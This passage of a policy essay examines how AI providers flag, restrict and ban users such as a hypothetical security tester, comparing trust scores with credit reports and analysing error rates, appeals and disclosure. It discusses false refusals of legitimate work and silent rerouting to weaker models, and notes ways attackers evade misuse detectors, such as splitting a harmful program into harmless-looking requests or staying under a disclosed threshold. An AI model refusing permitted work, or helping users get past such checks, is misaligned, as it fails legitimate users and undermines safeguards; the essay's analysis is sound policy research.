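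This is a good reason to ration human review. A provider could allow one appeal per decision, ask for evidence such as Ruth's written permission, and reserve careful review for bans and long restrictions. It does little to justify withholding notice, since automated messages cost almost nothing to send, although they will prompt some people to appeal.

### Freedom to choose customers

A provider might say that it shouldn't need a security reason to refuse a user, because a private company may generally choose its customers. The Cato Institute defends this freedom for banks. In 2018, Bank of America announced that it would stop doing business with certain gun manufacturers. It kept others as customers, and those it dropped could go to another bank. Cato wants Congress to repeal the secrecy rule so that banks can explain account closures, but it opposes forcing them to. It expects banks that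 don't explain closures to become known as unreliable and lose business.

The US government has recently moved towards limiting banks' discretion. *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say 'no', safely* (Thiruchelvam, 2026) describes the ability to turn a customer away as a basic risk management tool that has become "a political football". President Trump's order on "debanking", *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (White House, 2025), declared that banks must base decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses" instead of customers' politics, religion or lawful business. It told regulators to stop using reputation risk, roughly the danger that a customer will bring bad publicity, in ways that could lead banks to drop customers on those grounds. It also directed the Small Business Administration to make its lenders find clients they had unlawfully cut off on those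 grounds and try to reinstate them. But it gave customers no new right to sue.

Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that a final rule removing reputation risk from bank supervision took effect in June 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined the nine largest. Its preliminary findings (OCC, 2025) quoted a bank that had restricted industries whose activities, "while not illegal, are contrary to [the bank's] values". Some banks' policies could also trigger extra scrutiny of people with negative press coverage.

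The OCC published its final report in October 2026. The agency objected to broad policies without clear standards, according to a news summary, *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). "We are not forcing these banks to serve every customer," said Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC. The CFPB then began its own action against the banks, according to *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026) in Compliance Week. Banking experts saw political motives in the OCC's work, according to *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026), also in Compliance Week.

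There is little evidence that banks often close individuals' accounts over politics or religion. A Reuters review, carried in Insurance Journal as *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025), found that only 35 of 8,361 detailed complaints about closed accounts contained the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian". But customers who never learned why their accounts were closed were unlikely to name the reason in a complaint.

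A company's freedom to refuse someone also doesn't settle whether it may do so silently. US lenders choose their borrowers and still have to give reasons when they turn someone down. The argument from freedom to refuse is the only argument for discretion that would let a provider keep every restriction secret from every user, because it doesn't depend on what disclosure would reveal to an attacker. It relies on customers being able to leave. Ruth could take her work elsewhere if she knew that OpenAI was giving her worse answers than other people, but if the flag is secret, she may just conclude that the model isn't very good at security.

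## The case for auditing the system or not scoring people at all

Advocates of credit-style rights and defenders of provider discretion mostly assume that OpenAI will keep scoring Ruth. They disagree about what it should tell her and whether she should be able to appeal. Some critics would rather have an outside body test the whole scoring system, because one user's appeal is a poor way to find out whether it works. Others want providers to stop guessing whether Ruth is trustworthy and to decide based on her request or on something she can prove.

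### The burden on the user

*Slave to the Algorithm?* (Edwards and Veale, 2017) compares the right to an explanation with online consent. Consent is meant to let people control their data, but in practice they tick a box under a privacy policy that they haven't read and couldn't negotiate. Edwards and Veale fear a similar "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation. They think the history of credit shows that a right to information doesn't necessarily bring an effective remedy.

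To use her European rights, Ruth would have to request her data, wait up to three months, work out which requests mattered and write an appeal, all between jobs. If she won, OpenAI could restore her account and leave the threshold unchanged. Withdrawing her data wouldn't do much either. As Edwards and Veale point out, one person's records rarely make much difference to a trained model, so a whole group would have to demand erasure together.

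Explanations might also be worst for the people who most want them. One common method fits a simpler model around the person's case and takes the reasons from that model. The simpler model may fit unusual cases poorly, just as a straight line drawn through scattered points misses the outliers. People who find a decision about them strange are probably more likely than average to be unusual cases, such as a lone tester who writes exploits all week. This is a guess, and Edwards and Veale acknowledge that nobody had tested it.

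In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency. The most relevant here is that seeing how a system works doesn't give anyone the power to change it. Ruth could get a complete explanation of her flag from someone who isn't allowed to remove it. Ananny and Crawford would examine the whole arrangement of people and software, not only the algorithm. For Ruth, that includes the developer who tags her, the firm that checks her passport and the support staff.

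### Whether human review reduces errors

The usual remedy for a bad automated decision is to have a person check it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four justifications for such a right, including accuracy and the affected person's interest in giving their side, and finds that none works in general. He would keep machines out of decisions that need moral judgement or where there is nothing measurable to predict. In other cases, he prefers a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Huq is writing about governments, so applying his argument to OpenAI extends it.

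His main worry is that reviewers also make mistakes. He cites studies in which probation officers overrode a risk score and made the predictions less accurate.

The earlier example shows how this could happen with trust scores. The provider restricted 999 legitimate users and 90 attackers. Suppose they all appeal, and reviewers decide 90% of cases correctly. The reviewers restore about 899 legitimate users, a benefit of about $360,000 at $400 each, but they also restore 9 attackers. Suppose too that an attack does $4 million of damage and that one restricted attacker in 100 gives up, so restricting an attacker prevents $40,000 of damage on average. The nine mistakes then cost $360,000, which cancels the benefit. If reviewers are right 95% of the time, the appeals leave the provider's users and potential victims about $200,000 better off overall. The value of appeals therefore depends heavily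 on the reviewers' accuracy, which a provider can't measure just by counting the decisions they reverse.

Huq's essay in the magazine Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, describes MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 it labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent, about 85% of them wrongly. When people worked with the system, about 44% of their fraud findings were false. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors here, which is hard to reconcile with Huq's general claim, although people may have handled different kinds of cases. Huq replies that 44% is not much better than a coin flip, and that the real question is whether any affordable system could have detected fraud accurately. The state agency's revenues rose from $3 million to $69 million, so it had little reason to ask that question.

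He also expects richer and better-informed people to appeal more often, whether or not they have a good case. A large security firm could have a lawyer write to OpenAI the same day, while Ruth might give up.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) agree that people often review algorithmic output badly, but they think decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms can't yet handle and perhaps never will. Ruth's case raises the mostly factual question of whether her client gave permission, but also the question of whether a permanent ban is a fair response to one careless scan. The second question isn't mostly factual, and on Huq's own account a machine shouldn't decide it.

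### What an auditor would check

Huq wants a mandatory audit or an ombudsman instead of individual lawsuits. The reviewer would check the overall error rate and whether the errors fall mainly on vulnerable groups, and would make the designer justify the system against the best available technology. Edwards and Veale similarly want regulators and civil society groups to review systems "in the round". In their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they ask whether a right to an explanation should give way to a "right to better decisions".

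These proposals don't specify an acceptable error rate. For trust scores, a regulator could set minimum accuracy levels, make providers publish their false refusal rates, give outside auditors access to account records, and fine companies that miss those levels or misreport their results.

An auditor could measure false refusals without waiting for anyone to complain. If the auditor picks 200 of the example's 1,089 restricted accounts at random and investigates each properly, about 183 should turn out to be legitimate, and the estimate should be within about four percentage points of the true share, 92%. Missed attackers are much harder to count. Only 10 remain among the 98,911 unrestricted accounts, so the auditor would have to investigate almost 10,000 accounts to expect to find one. The auditor would probably do better to open test accounts, imitate known attacks and see how many the provider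 catches.

The minimum would also be hard to set. If a regulator required at least half of restricted accounts to belong to attackers, Ruth would be much safer, but the provider could comply by restricting only the most blatant cases. The regulator would need to limit both wrongful restrictions and missed attackers. It would also need to accept that a provider facing catastrophic misuse will restrict more innocent people than one worried about spam.

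### The user who is locked out today

If Ruth's contract ends on Friday, an auditor's report in March that most restrictions were mistaken will come too late to help her. An auditor who samples accounts also wouldn't normally have her client's written permission, which may be the only thing that distinguishes her from an attacker.

Supporters of audits may reply that an audit can help people who never appeal. If an auditor traces 2,000 bad restrictions to one faulty rule, a regulator could order the provider to lift them all, including those that users never noticed. After its Daybreak error, OpenAI instead left people to reapply.

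This is a good reply for delays and silent flags, which few people will ever contest, but it seems too weak for bans. An ombudsman could take urgent cases, but Ruth would then still be making an individual appeal, only to someone more independent. The arithmetic above is a reason to check reviewers' accuracy, and perhaps to give difficult cases to better reviewers, but it gives little reason to leave a wrongly banned person with nobody to write to.

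### The case against predicting people

An auditor might make a trust score more accurate without asking whether a company should be scoring people's dispositions at all. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction.

Many trust scores fall outside this definition. If OpenAI restricted every account with ten flags, it would be applying a rule that someone wrote. ChatGPT's age estimate doesn't qualify either, because a person's age is a fact about the present. A model would qualify if it read months of Ruth's conversations and estimated how likely she was to attack someone. Providers haven't published enough to show how many of their systems work like that.

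Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that drops its minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and a computerised assessment that predicts their accident risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers do badly and some families move house to improve their chances. Teenagers who pass take more risks because they now believe they are safe drivers. Anyone who fails can appeal, but nobody can tell them what to appeal against. Wang and colleagues think most real systems of this kind are no better, and that we have got used to them.

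They examined eight real systems, including the lender Upstart's, and found at least some evidence of seven flaws in every one, though much of it was partial or circumstantial. Three of the flaws seem especially relevant to trust scores:

- The system may measure the wrong thing. Optum's ImpactPro predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their needs, although people who struggle to get care can be cheap and very ill. Flags are a stand-in for harm, and providers seldom find out which flagged users did any.
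- People are hard to predict. Epic, a health technology company, claimed that its sepsis tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a measure called AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random one who doesn't. A later study found 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5.
- A correct prediction may not lead to a useful decision. OpenAI might correctly identify an attacker, restrict him and achieve nothing, because he switches to another model.

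Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can justify them, whereas at present critics usually have to prove that a system is harmful. Wang and colleagues allow private companies more latitude than governments, but less when people have few alternatives or a lot to lose. On that view, OpenAI would have to justify a predictive ban on Ruth's account quite thoroughly, but would hardly have to justify a delay of a few seconds.

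Wang and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, using categories that people can understand. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities offered them by age, occupation and medical condition instead of calculating each person's risk of death. People could see roughly when their turn would come, and could argue about whether health workers should go first. Anthropic's Red Team tier partly works this way, since a small firm can check whether it has two certified testers before it applies. But categories are crude. Ruth has only one certified tester, so she doesn't qualify, though she may be better at the job than many people who do. Because Anthropic limits the tier to 75 users, it could also try another of Wang and colleagues' suggestions, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

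### How to prove one fact anonymously

If access depends on something Ruth can prove, the provider may end up knowing much more about her than it needs to. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on anonymous credentials, which let people prove one statement about themselves and nothing else. A check that Ruth is over 18 could work like this:

1. Ruth shows an issuer, such as the office that issues driving licences, proof of her date of birth. Her phone generates a long random number, k, and keeps it secret.
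2. The issuer signs a digital credential that ties k to her date of birth, using a method that lets it sign k without seeing it. Her phone stores the credential.
3. OpenAI asks her to prove that she is over 18.
4. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a credential from this issuer with a date of birth more than 18 years ago. It doesn't send the credential, the date or her name.
5. OpenAI checks the proof using the issuer's public key, a number that the issuer publishes so that anyone can verify its signatures. OpenAI learns only that the answer is yes.

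A well-known example shows how a zero-knowledge proof works. Ruth has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

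*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this kind of technology to prove that an account belongs to a real person. Three of its authors worked at OpenAI. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential. Ruth would have a different pseudonym with each company, and the companies couldn't link them, even with the issuer's help. Her phone could compute each pseudonym as P = H(k, s), where s is the name of the service and H is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. OpenAI would see the same P whenever she signed up, so it could limit her to one account, or ban her, without knowing who she was.

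This would address OpenAI's worry about banned attackers who return under new names. It would also make a mistaken ban much worse, because Ruth couldn't start again with a new email address. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, partly to protect users' freedom. That would give Ruth and an attacker the same few extra chances.

Civil liberties groups distrust the whole approach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned in 2025 that where privacy law is weak, little restricts what a company can ask people to prove. For example, OpenAI could accept an anonymous proof of age and then ask for the user's employer and home address. In 2026 EFF called age checks based on zero-knowledge proofs "gameable" and "hackable", and objected to creating a single point of failure for internet access. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, by researchers at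 the browser company Brave, adds that credentials from central authorities could exclude people and give those authorities a new means of control.

The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, replies that the problem is bad implementation and that audits against international standards can catch it. It supports "double-blind" checks, in which the age checker doesn't learn which service the person is using and the service doesn't learn who they are. This would improve on ChatGPT's current check, in which Persona handles the selfie or ID. But it wouldn't address EFF's point about companies that ask for too much, because preventing that requires a legal limit.

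These disputes are about age checks. Security work is a harder case because no office can certify that Ruth means well. But her client could sign a credential saying that its holder may test a particular website until the end of June, which would be better evidence about the job than a photo of her passport.

### What request-only rules would miss

The strictest version of this position would have the provider look only at the request. Suppose a model receives 1,000 similarly worded requests for working exploits, 950 from legitimate testers and 50 from attackers. If the provider can't tell them apart by the wording, it has to help all the attackers or refuse all the testers. If 600 of the testers can prove that they have permission and none of the attackers can, the provider can cut its false refusals from 950 to 350. This is a strong reason to accept proof of attributes such as permission,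 though doing so does little for testers who have no credential.

OpenAI's stated preference for objective criteria comes fairly close to this position, though Daybreak's unexplained "risk considerations" don't fit it.

Misuse spread over many requests is a more serious problem. An attacker could ask for a harmful program in 40 harmless-looking pieces, and a provider that judged each request separately would help with all of them. Opponents of prediction can reply that the provider may review an account's history to establish what someone has done, which is different from predicting what they will do. It could then ban the attacker for building the program. But providers will often want to act on suspicion, before the program is finished, so the distinction won't always hold. It still matters to Ruth, because she can produce the owner's permission if OpenAI accuses her of breaking into a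 particular website, but she has no comparable way to disprove a 3% chance that she will attack someone next month.

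## How often scores are wrong and whether disputes correct them

Ruth's claim to an appeal is much stronger if OpenAI often flags honest people, and stronger still if appeals usually correct the mistake. Researchers have measured how often credit reports are wrong and how often disputes correct them, because Congress told the FTC in 2003 to study the reports' accuracy. For AI accounts, the evidence consists of counts of bans and appeals, which are easy to misread, and a few admitted mistakes.

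### The FTC's accuracy study

The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) describes what is probably still the most careful study of credit report errors. Researchers wrote to roughly 28,500 people from the credit bureaus' files, and 1,001 took part. With a trained helper, each participant checked their reports from all three national bureaus, 2,968 reports in total. They looked for errors in anything that affects a credit score, such as late payments or debts in collection, but not for other mistakes, such as a wrong address.

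When someone found an error, the helper prepared a dispute letter for them to send. FICO calculated what the person's score would be if every error they alleged were corrected. After the bureaus replied, the researchers rescored the original report with only the bureaus' corrections added, so that a new credit card or missed payment in the meantime couldn't affect the result.

Of the 1,001 people, 263 (26%) found at least one possible error of this kind. After disputes, 206 (21%) had at least one change made to their credit reports, and 129 (13%) had a change in their score. For 52 people (5.2%), the score rose enough to move them into a better risk tier, where a lender would probably offer a cheaper car loan.

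People who think credit reports are full of mistakes tend to cite the 26%, and people who think the system works tend to cite the 5.2%. The lower figure is closer to what matters to a borrower. But a small error can matter a lot near a threshold, and the FTC points out that a single point can move someone into another tier. Similarly, if OpenAI restricted accounts at ten flags, Ruth would lose access to the model over one false flag if she already had nine, but the same flag would have no effect if she had three.

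Even the 21% only approximates the error rate. A bureau must change or delete an entry that nobody verifies, so some true entries disappear because a bank didn't reply. But some of the 56 people who got no changes may have been right. The FTC also reports that the share falls to 9.7% if only people who had every disputed item changed count as having a confirmed error.

The study also provides almost no evidence about errors in people's favour, because few people dispute those. An equivalent study of AI accounts would measure false refusals but not missed attackers.

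Only 3.9% of the people invited took part, and they may have been the ones who already suspected a problem. They had more than twice as many disputed accounts as people who ignored the invitation. This could make the error rates too high, or too low if their earlier disputes had already corrected some mistakes. Participants were also much better educated than the general population, and less educated participants had more errors, which suggests that the true rate is higher. The FTC expected these biases to be modest.

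### Why other studies found different rates

The Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC) had published its own study in 2011, which the FTC describes as work for the credit reporting industry. It covered 2,338 people and 3,876 reports. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, set the two sets of results side by side. All the figures below are shares of reports:

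| Result | FTC | PERC | PERC, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible error of any kind | 23.9% | 19.1% | not adjusted |
| Score rose after a dispute | 6.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Score rose by 25 points or more | 2.0% | just under 1% | 1.9% |
| Person moved to a better risk tier | 2.2% | just under 0.6% | 1.2% |

Part of the gap exists because PERC's participants had no helper, and fewer of them disputed the errors they found. The adjusted column assumes that the people who didn't dispute would have done as well as those who did. That is probably too optimistic, since people with a strong case are more likely to dispute. Turner and colleagues, who work for PERC, conclude that the studies corroborate each other. That seems fair for score increases, but the FTC's figure for moves to better risk tiers is still nearly twice PERC's after the adjustment.

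The FTC's figure for moves to a better credit tier drops from 5.2% to 2.2% when it counts reports instead of people. If two people in ten each have an error on one of their three reports, 20% of the people have an error but only 6.7% of the reports do. Journalists and campaigners have often compared one kind of figure with the other, though both are correct. A provider could similarly make its error rate look low by announcing that it wrongly flags one request in 1,000, when an ordinary user may send enough requests to have a much higher chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

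Volunteers report much higher rates. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024) surveyed 4,308 volunteers who had tried to check their credit reports. Of those who succeeded, 44% found an error and 27% found one about a debt. But in a nationally representative survey from October 2023, only 11% of people who had ever checked their report had found an error.

The volunteers had just looked at their reports, with instructions on what to look for, while people in the representative survey might have been remembering a quick glance years before. The 44% also includes errors that the FTC left out, such as an old address. And people who find a mistake have more reason to fill in a survey about mistakes.

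The error rate also depends on who volunteers. The 2021 round of the same project found account errors for only 11% of participants, compared with 27% in 2024. The CFPB thought the 2021 figure was probably too low because the volunteers came disproportionately from groups with fewer errors. In the 2024 group, about 35% had household incomes under $20,000. Since the two rounds used similar methods, the different mix of volunteers could explain the gap without credit reports having become much worse in three years.

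About a quarter of the 2024 respondents couldn't get their reports. The bureaus check people's identity by asking about their records, which works badly when those records are wrong. One person couldn't get past questions about her ex-husband and his wife, apparently because her file was wrong, so she couldn't see the file to correct it.

### What happens to a dispute

Among the 262 people in the FTC study who filed disputes, 37% had every item dealt with in some way, 42% had only some items changed and 21% had none changed. They had expert help, which most people don't have. In a representative survey by Consumer Reports in January 2021, 57% of those who had found errors said they got them corrected after a dispute.

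In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Nearly a third of them (37) now accepted that the disputed entry was right, which is a good reason not to count every complaint as an error. The other 84 still thought something was wrong, and half of them planned to give up disputing it. If all 84 were right, about 8% of the original participants had an error that remained after a professionally prepared dispute.

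Corrections tended to last. The FTC found that deleted negative information had reappeared for only two people, about 1% of those whose reports the bureaus had changed.

Disputes may fail so often because of how bureaus handle them. In 2011 people contacted the bureaus about eight million times to dispute between 32 and 38 million items, according to the car finance trade publication F&I Magazine. The CFPB found in 2012 that the bureaus passed about 85% of disputed items to the furnishers that had supplied the information and settled the rest themselves.

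Credit bureaus passed on to lenders very little of what people said in their disputes. According to Sovern's blog post on the CFPB's findings, the bureaus reduced each dispute to one or two numeric codes and added explanatory text in only 26% of cases. They generally didn't forward the person's documents. A borrower could send a bank statement proving that she had paid on time, and the lender might receive only a code for the type of dispute. The lender would then check its own records, find the same missed payment and confirm it.

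The bureaus' system can now carry more than this, but some furnishers still didn't properly review the documents in 2019, according to a National Consumer Law Center report that Consumer Reports cites. Staffing may be part of the reason. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 people responding to disputes about 38 million items, according to ProPublica (2026). That is roughly 890 items per person every working day, so software must have handled most of them. TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since added staff but wouldn't say how many.

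Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, told ProPublica that her score had fallen by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. The loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible for it. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified it. When she tried again by certified mail, TransUnion sent a postcard saying it believed the letter hadn't come from her. She sued in January 2026.

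Ruth's appeal could go wrong in the same way. If OpenAI's reviewer sees the flags and the policy category but not her client's written permission, the reviewer can only confirm that the requests looked like an attack, which nobody disputes.

### Complaint data from 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come from complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to companies and records their responses. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2025. Of the complaints they received, companies closed 40% with relief, which usually means changing something on a report, and 51% with only an explanation.

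The share of complaints for which a credit bureau gives relief can change sharply within a year, so a 40% relief rate does not show that 40% of complaints were justified. ProPublica found that Experian gave relief for nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved between the summer and October of 2025. There was no similar decline at Equifax, which had agreed to a consent order about its dispute handling just before the Trump administration took office. ProPublica links the declines to the weakening of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). TransUnion says it now handles complaints from third parties differently, and Experian says it investigates all legitimate complaints.

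By contrast, the CFPB reports that the number of complaints the three bureaus closed with relief rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. It also says that companies had been using "relief" to mean different things, and that misuse of the complaint system had made the data unreliable. These claims are compatible with ProPublica's analysis. Experian can have contributed very little to the 2.1 million, so the growth must have come from the other two bureaus, probably mostly from Equifax.

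Large swings had happened before. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB*, a trade magazine article, the three bureaus together reported relief for nearly 25% of complaints about inaccurate reports from people who said they had already tried the bureau in 2019, and for under 2% of such complaints in 2021. Credit reports surely didn't become that much more accurate in two years. The rate at which a company grants relief depends heavily on who is complaining, how the company classifies its replies, and whether a regulator is watching.

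Credit bureaus and consumers often disagree about whether a dispute took place. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that about 90% of people who complained said they had already disputed the problem. Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure matched or exceeded what consumers reported. In the most recent months, all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to respond. A regulator can see these disagreements, but if a user says she appealed and OpenAI has no record of it, nobody else has a record either.

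### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic has published counts of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans for each half-year since the second half of 2024. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end with the decision reversed. Here it is calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
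|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

These percentages don't show how often Anthropic bans the wrong person, mainly because so few people appeal. In the first half of 2026, there were about 11 million more bans than appeals. If the overturned bans were the only mistakes, Anthropic got 0.4% of its bans wrong. If the error rate for all bans equaled the success rate of appeals, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number could be even higher, because reviewers may reject valid appeals.

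The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because spammers have little reason to appeal. But some innocent people won't appeal either, because they don't see the email, don't expect an answer or have already moved to a competitor.

The credit industry once drew a similar conclusion from similar data. Turner and colleagues describe a 1992 study, commissioned by the bureaus' trade association, of people whom lenders had refused. Only 8% asked for their credit report. The decisions that lenders later reversed implied that errors had caused 0.24% of refusals. This was more like a minimum, because people who never saw their reports could not find errors in them. When the FTC later had people check their reports whether or not they had a complaint, 5.2% had an error serious enough to change their risk tier. The two studies measured different outcomes in different groups, but a count of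 successful complaints can clearly fall far below the number of errors.

Anthropic may also have changed what it counts. In August 2025, it described its enforcement as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, it had added violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. Someone who logged in from an unsupported country could now appear in the same total as someone who asked for malware. Mistakes about location should be easier to prove than mistakes about misuse, which would raise the overturn rate even if Anthropic judged misuse no worse than before.

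In Anthropic's latest figures, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold from the previous half-year, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. If the old overturn rate had continued, about 13,000 appeals would have succeeded instead of 42,000. Anthropic may have introduced a less accurate check, started reviewing appeals more generously, or banned a different kind of user. The first would be bad for users and the second good, but we can't tell from the published totals which happened.

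The table leaves out all measures short of a ban, such as delays, weaker models and extra refusals, which probably affect far more people.

### Mistakes that OpenAI and its users have reported

OpenAI has admitted at least one error in its own checks, the verification fault that led it to remove access from some Daybreak Blue accounts. The removals suggest that OpenAI had presumably approved people it hadn't properly checked, though some of them were probably who they said they were. OpenAI's help page doesn't give the number of accounts, so the incident doesn't show how often verification fails.

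An earlier complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wrote that false cybersecurity triggers were locking people out of the model. The user also quoted a notice in which OpenAI said it planned to add notifications to make users "aware that they are being rerouted". Until then, at least some users could be moved to another model without a message explaining why.

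Like other users' complaints, the thread is weak evidence about how many triggers were false, but it shows why appeal figures would miss this kind of error. People who don't know they are using a weaker model will complain about the model, if at all, rather than appeal.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* similarly describes adult subscribers whom ChatGPT's age prediction placed in the teen version, but it relies on individual complaints and gives no error rate. Age prediction would be one of the easiest trust scores to test, though. OpenAI could invite a random sample of users to verify their age, compare the results with its predictions, and publish how many adults it had misclassified.

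### Why most flags can be wrong even when the detector is good

Because malicious users are rare, a detector can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, if a provider has 10 million users and 1 in 10,000 is malicious, a detector that catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 950 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones.

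Suppose a provider has 1,000 malicious users and 9,999,000 legitimate ones, and its detector flags 950 of the malicious users and 9,999 of the legitimate ones. About 91% of the 10,949 people flagged have done nothing wrong. The company would still be tempted to advertise the detector as 99.9% accurate, because it gave the right answer for that share of all users.

In general, the share of flagged users who are malicious is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of all users who are malicious, d is the share of those whom the detector catches, and f is the share of legitimate users it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on p, called the base rate. With the same detector and the same 10 million users:

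| Malicious users | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

This is why a detector that works well for a common problem can work badly for a rare one. If 10% of an app's users are teenagers, and an age predictor is right about 95% of teenagers and 95% of adults, about a third of the people it puts in the teen version will be adults. The cybersecurity detector in the first row wrongly flags legitimate users 50 times less often, but a much larger share of its flags are wrong. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one legitimate user in 10,500.

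It also explains why a laboratory test can be misleading. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult test of its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor, 37.1% of the flagged prompts were risky. Ordinary traffic should contain easier cases, which would raise that figure, but a much smaller share of risky prompts, which would lower it. Ruth therefore can't use the 37.1% to judge how likely a flag on a real account is to be correct.

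Errors add up when a system uses more sources or repeats its checks. Turner and colleagues give the example of a credit bureau that collects data from ten sources, each with errors for 1% of people. Close to 10% of people will then have an error somewhere in their file. If the AI provider ran its check every month and wrongly flagged different people each time, it would flag about 119,000 legitimate users at least once in a year. In practice it would tend to flag a smaller group repeatedly, because work like Ruth's looks like an attack every month.

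The example also shows how little we can learn from an overturn rate. If 3.5% of the flagged users appealed, as in Anthropic's latest figures, there would be about 350 appeals from legitimate users and 33 from attackers. Reviewers who rejected every attacker's appeal but accepted only 12% of those from legitimate users would overturn 42 decisions, or 11% of the appeals. A provider whose reviewers made no mistakes could also report 11% if most of its appeals came from attackers.

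### What a second check changes

The provider could send all 10,949 flagged accounts through a second check before restricting anyone. Suppose this check recognises 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate users. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, the provider would restrict about 902 attackers and 500 legitimate users. The share of restrictions that are correct would rise from 9% to 64%.

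The second check also lets about 48 more attackers through. If, as assumed earlier, restricting an attacker prevents $40,000 of damage on average and a false refusal costs $400, those attackers do about $1.9 million of damage, while sparing 9,499 legitimate users saves $3.8 million. The second check is therefore worth having if it costs less than the difference.

The check's value depends on its mistakes being independent of the first model's. If the provider asks another model to read the same prompts, that model may flag Ruth for the same reasons. If the check wrongly confirmed half of the flags on legitimate users, about 5,000 of those users would stay restricted, and only 15% of the restrictions would be correct. The savings would be about $2 million, barely more than the damage from the attackers the check let through. A human reviewer who reads only the flagged prompts might do little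 better. The credit bureaus had much the same problem when they sent a lender a code and asked it to recheck its own records.

An independent check needs information that the detector didn't use. In Sergio Ramirez's case, TransUnion could easily have caught its mistake by comparing birth dates as well as names. Consumer Reports wants bureaus to match a person's full name, birth date and all nine digits of their Social Security number before adding information to a file. For Ruth, the best equivalent is her client's written permission, ideally confirmed with the client, since an attacker could forge a letter.

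The number of users who stay wrongly restricted also depends on whether the provider checks every flagged account or waits for appeals. If only 3.5% of the 9,999 wrongly flagged users appealed, reviewers who were right 95% of the time would restore about 330 of them and leave nearly 9,700 restricted. Checking every flagged account with the same accuracy would leave about 500 wrongly restricted. At 15 minutes per account, the full review would take about 2,700 hours, which is manageable for a company with 10 million users.

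But OpenAI doesn't have Ruth's letter from her client, and can't check it unless she sends it. To send it, she would have to know that OpenAI had flagged her and that proof of her client's permission could change the result.

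## Whether giving reasons helps refused users or attackers

Giving Ruth reasons could mean anything from a one-line notice to publishing the whole scoring rule, and people who argue about it often have different amounts in mind. The table separates five levels of disclosure, using invented details of Ruth's case:

| Level | What OpenAI might tell Ruth | What an attacker could do with the same information |
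|---|---|---|
| Existence | We have limited your account. | Open a new account or switch to a competitor |
| Category | The limit concerns cybersecurity. | Very little, since he knows what he was doing |
| Principal reasons | You asked for working exploits against a login page on 3, 4 and 5 November. | Work out which requests the detector caught and which it missed |
| Reversing change | We will lift the limit if you send the site owner's written permission. | Nothing, unless he can fake the change |
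| Full rule | We limit any account with ten flagged requests in five days. | Stay just under ten |

Lenders must by law give the principal reasons for a refusal. OpenAI's warning emails seem to give only the category, and the company hasn't said that it tells users about the flag that makes GPT-6 Astra more cautious.
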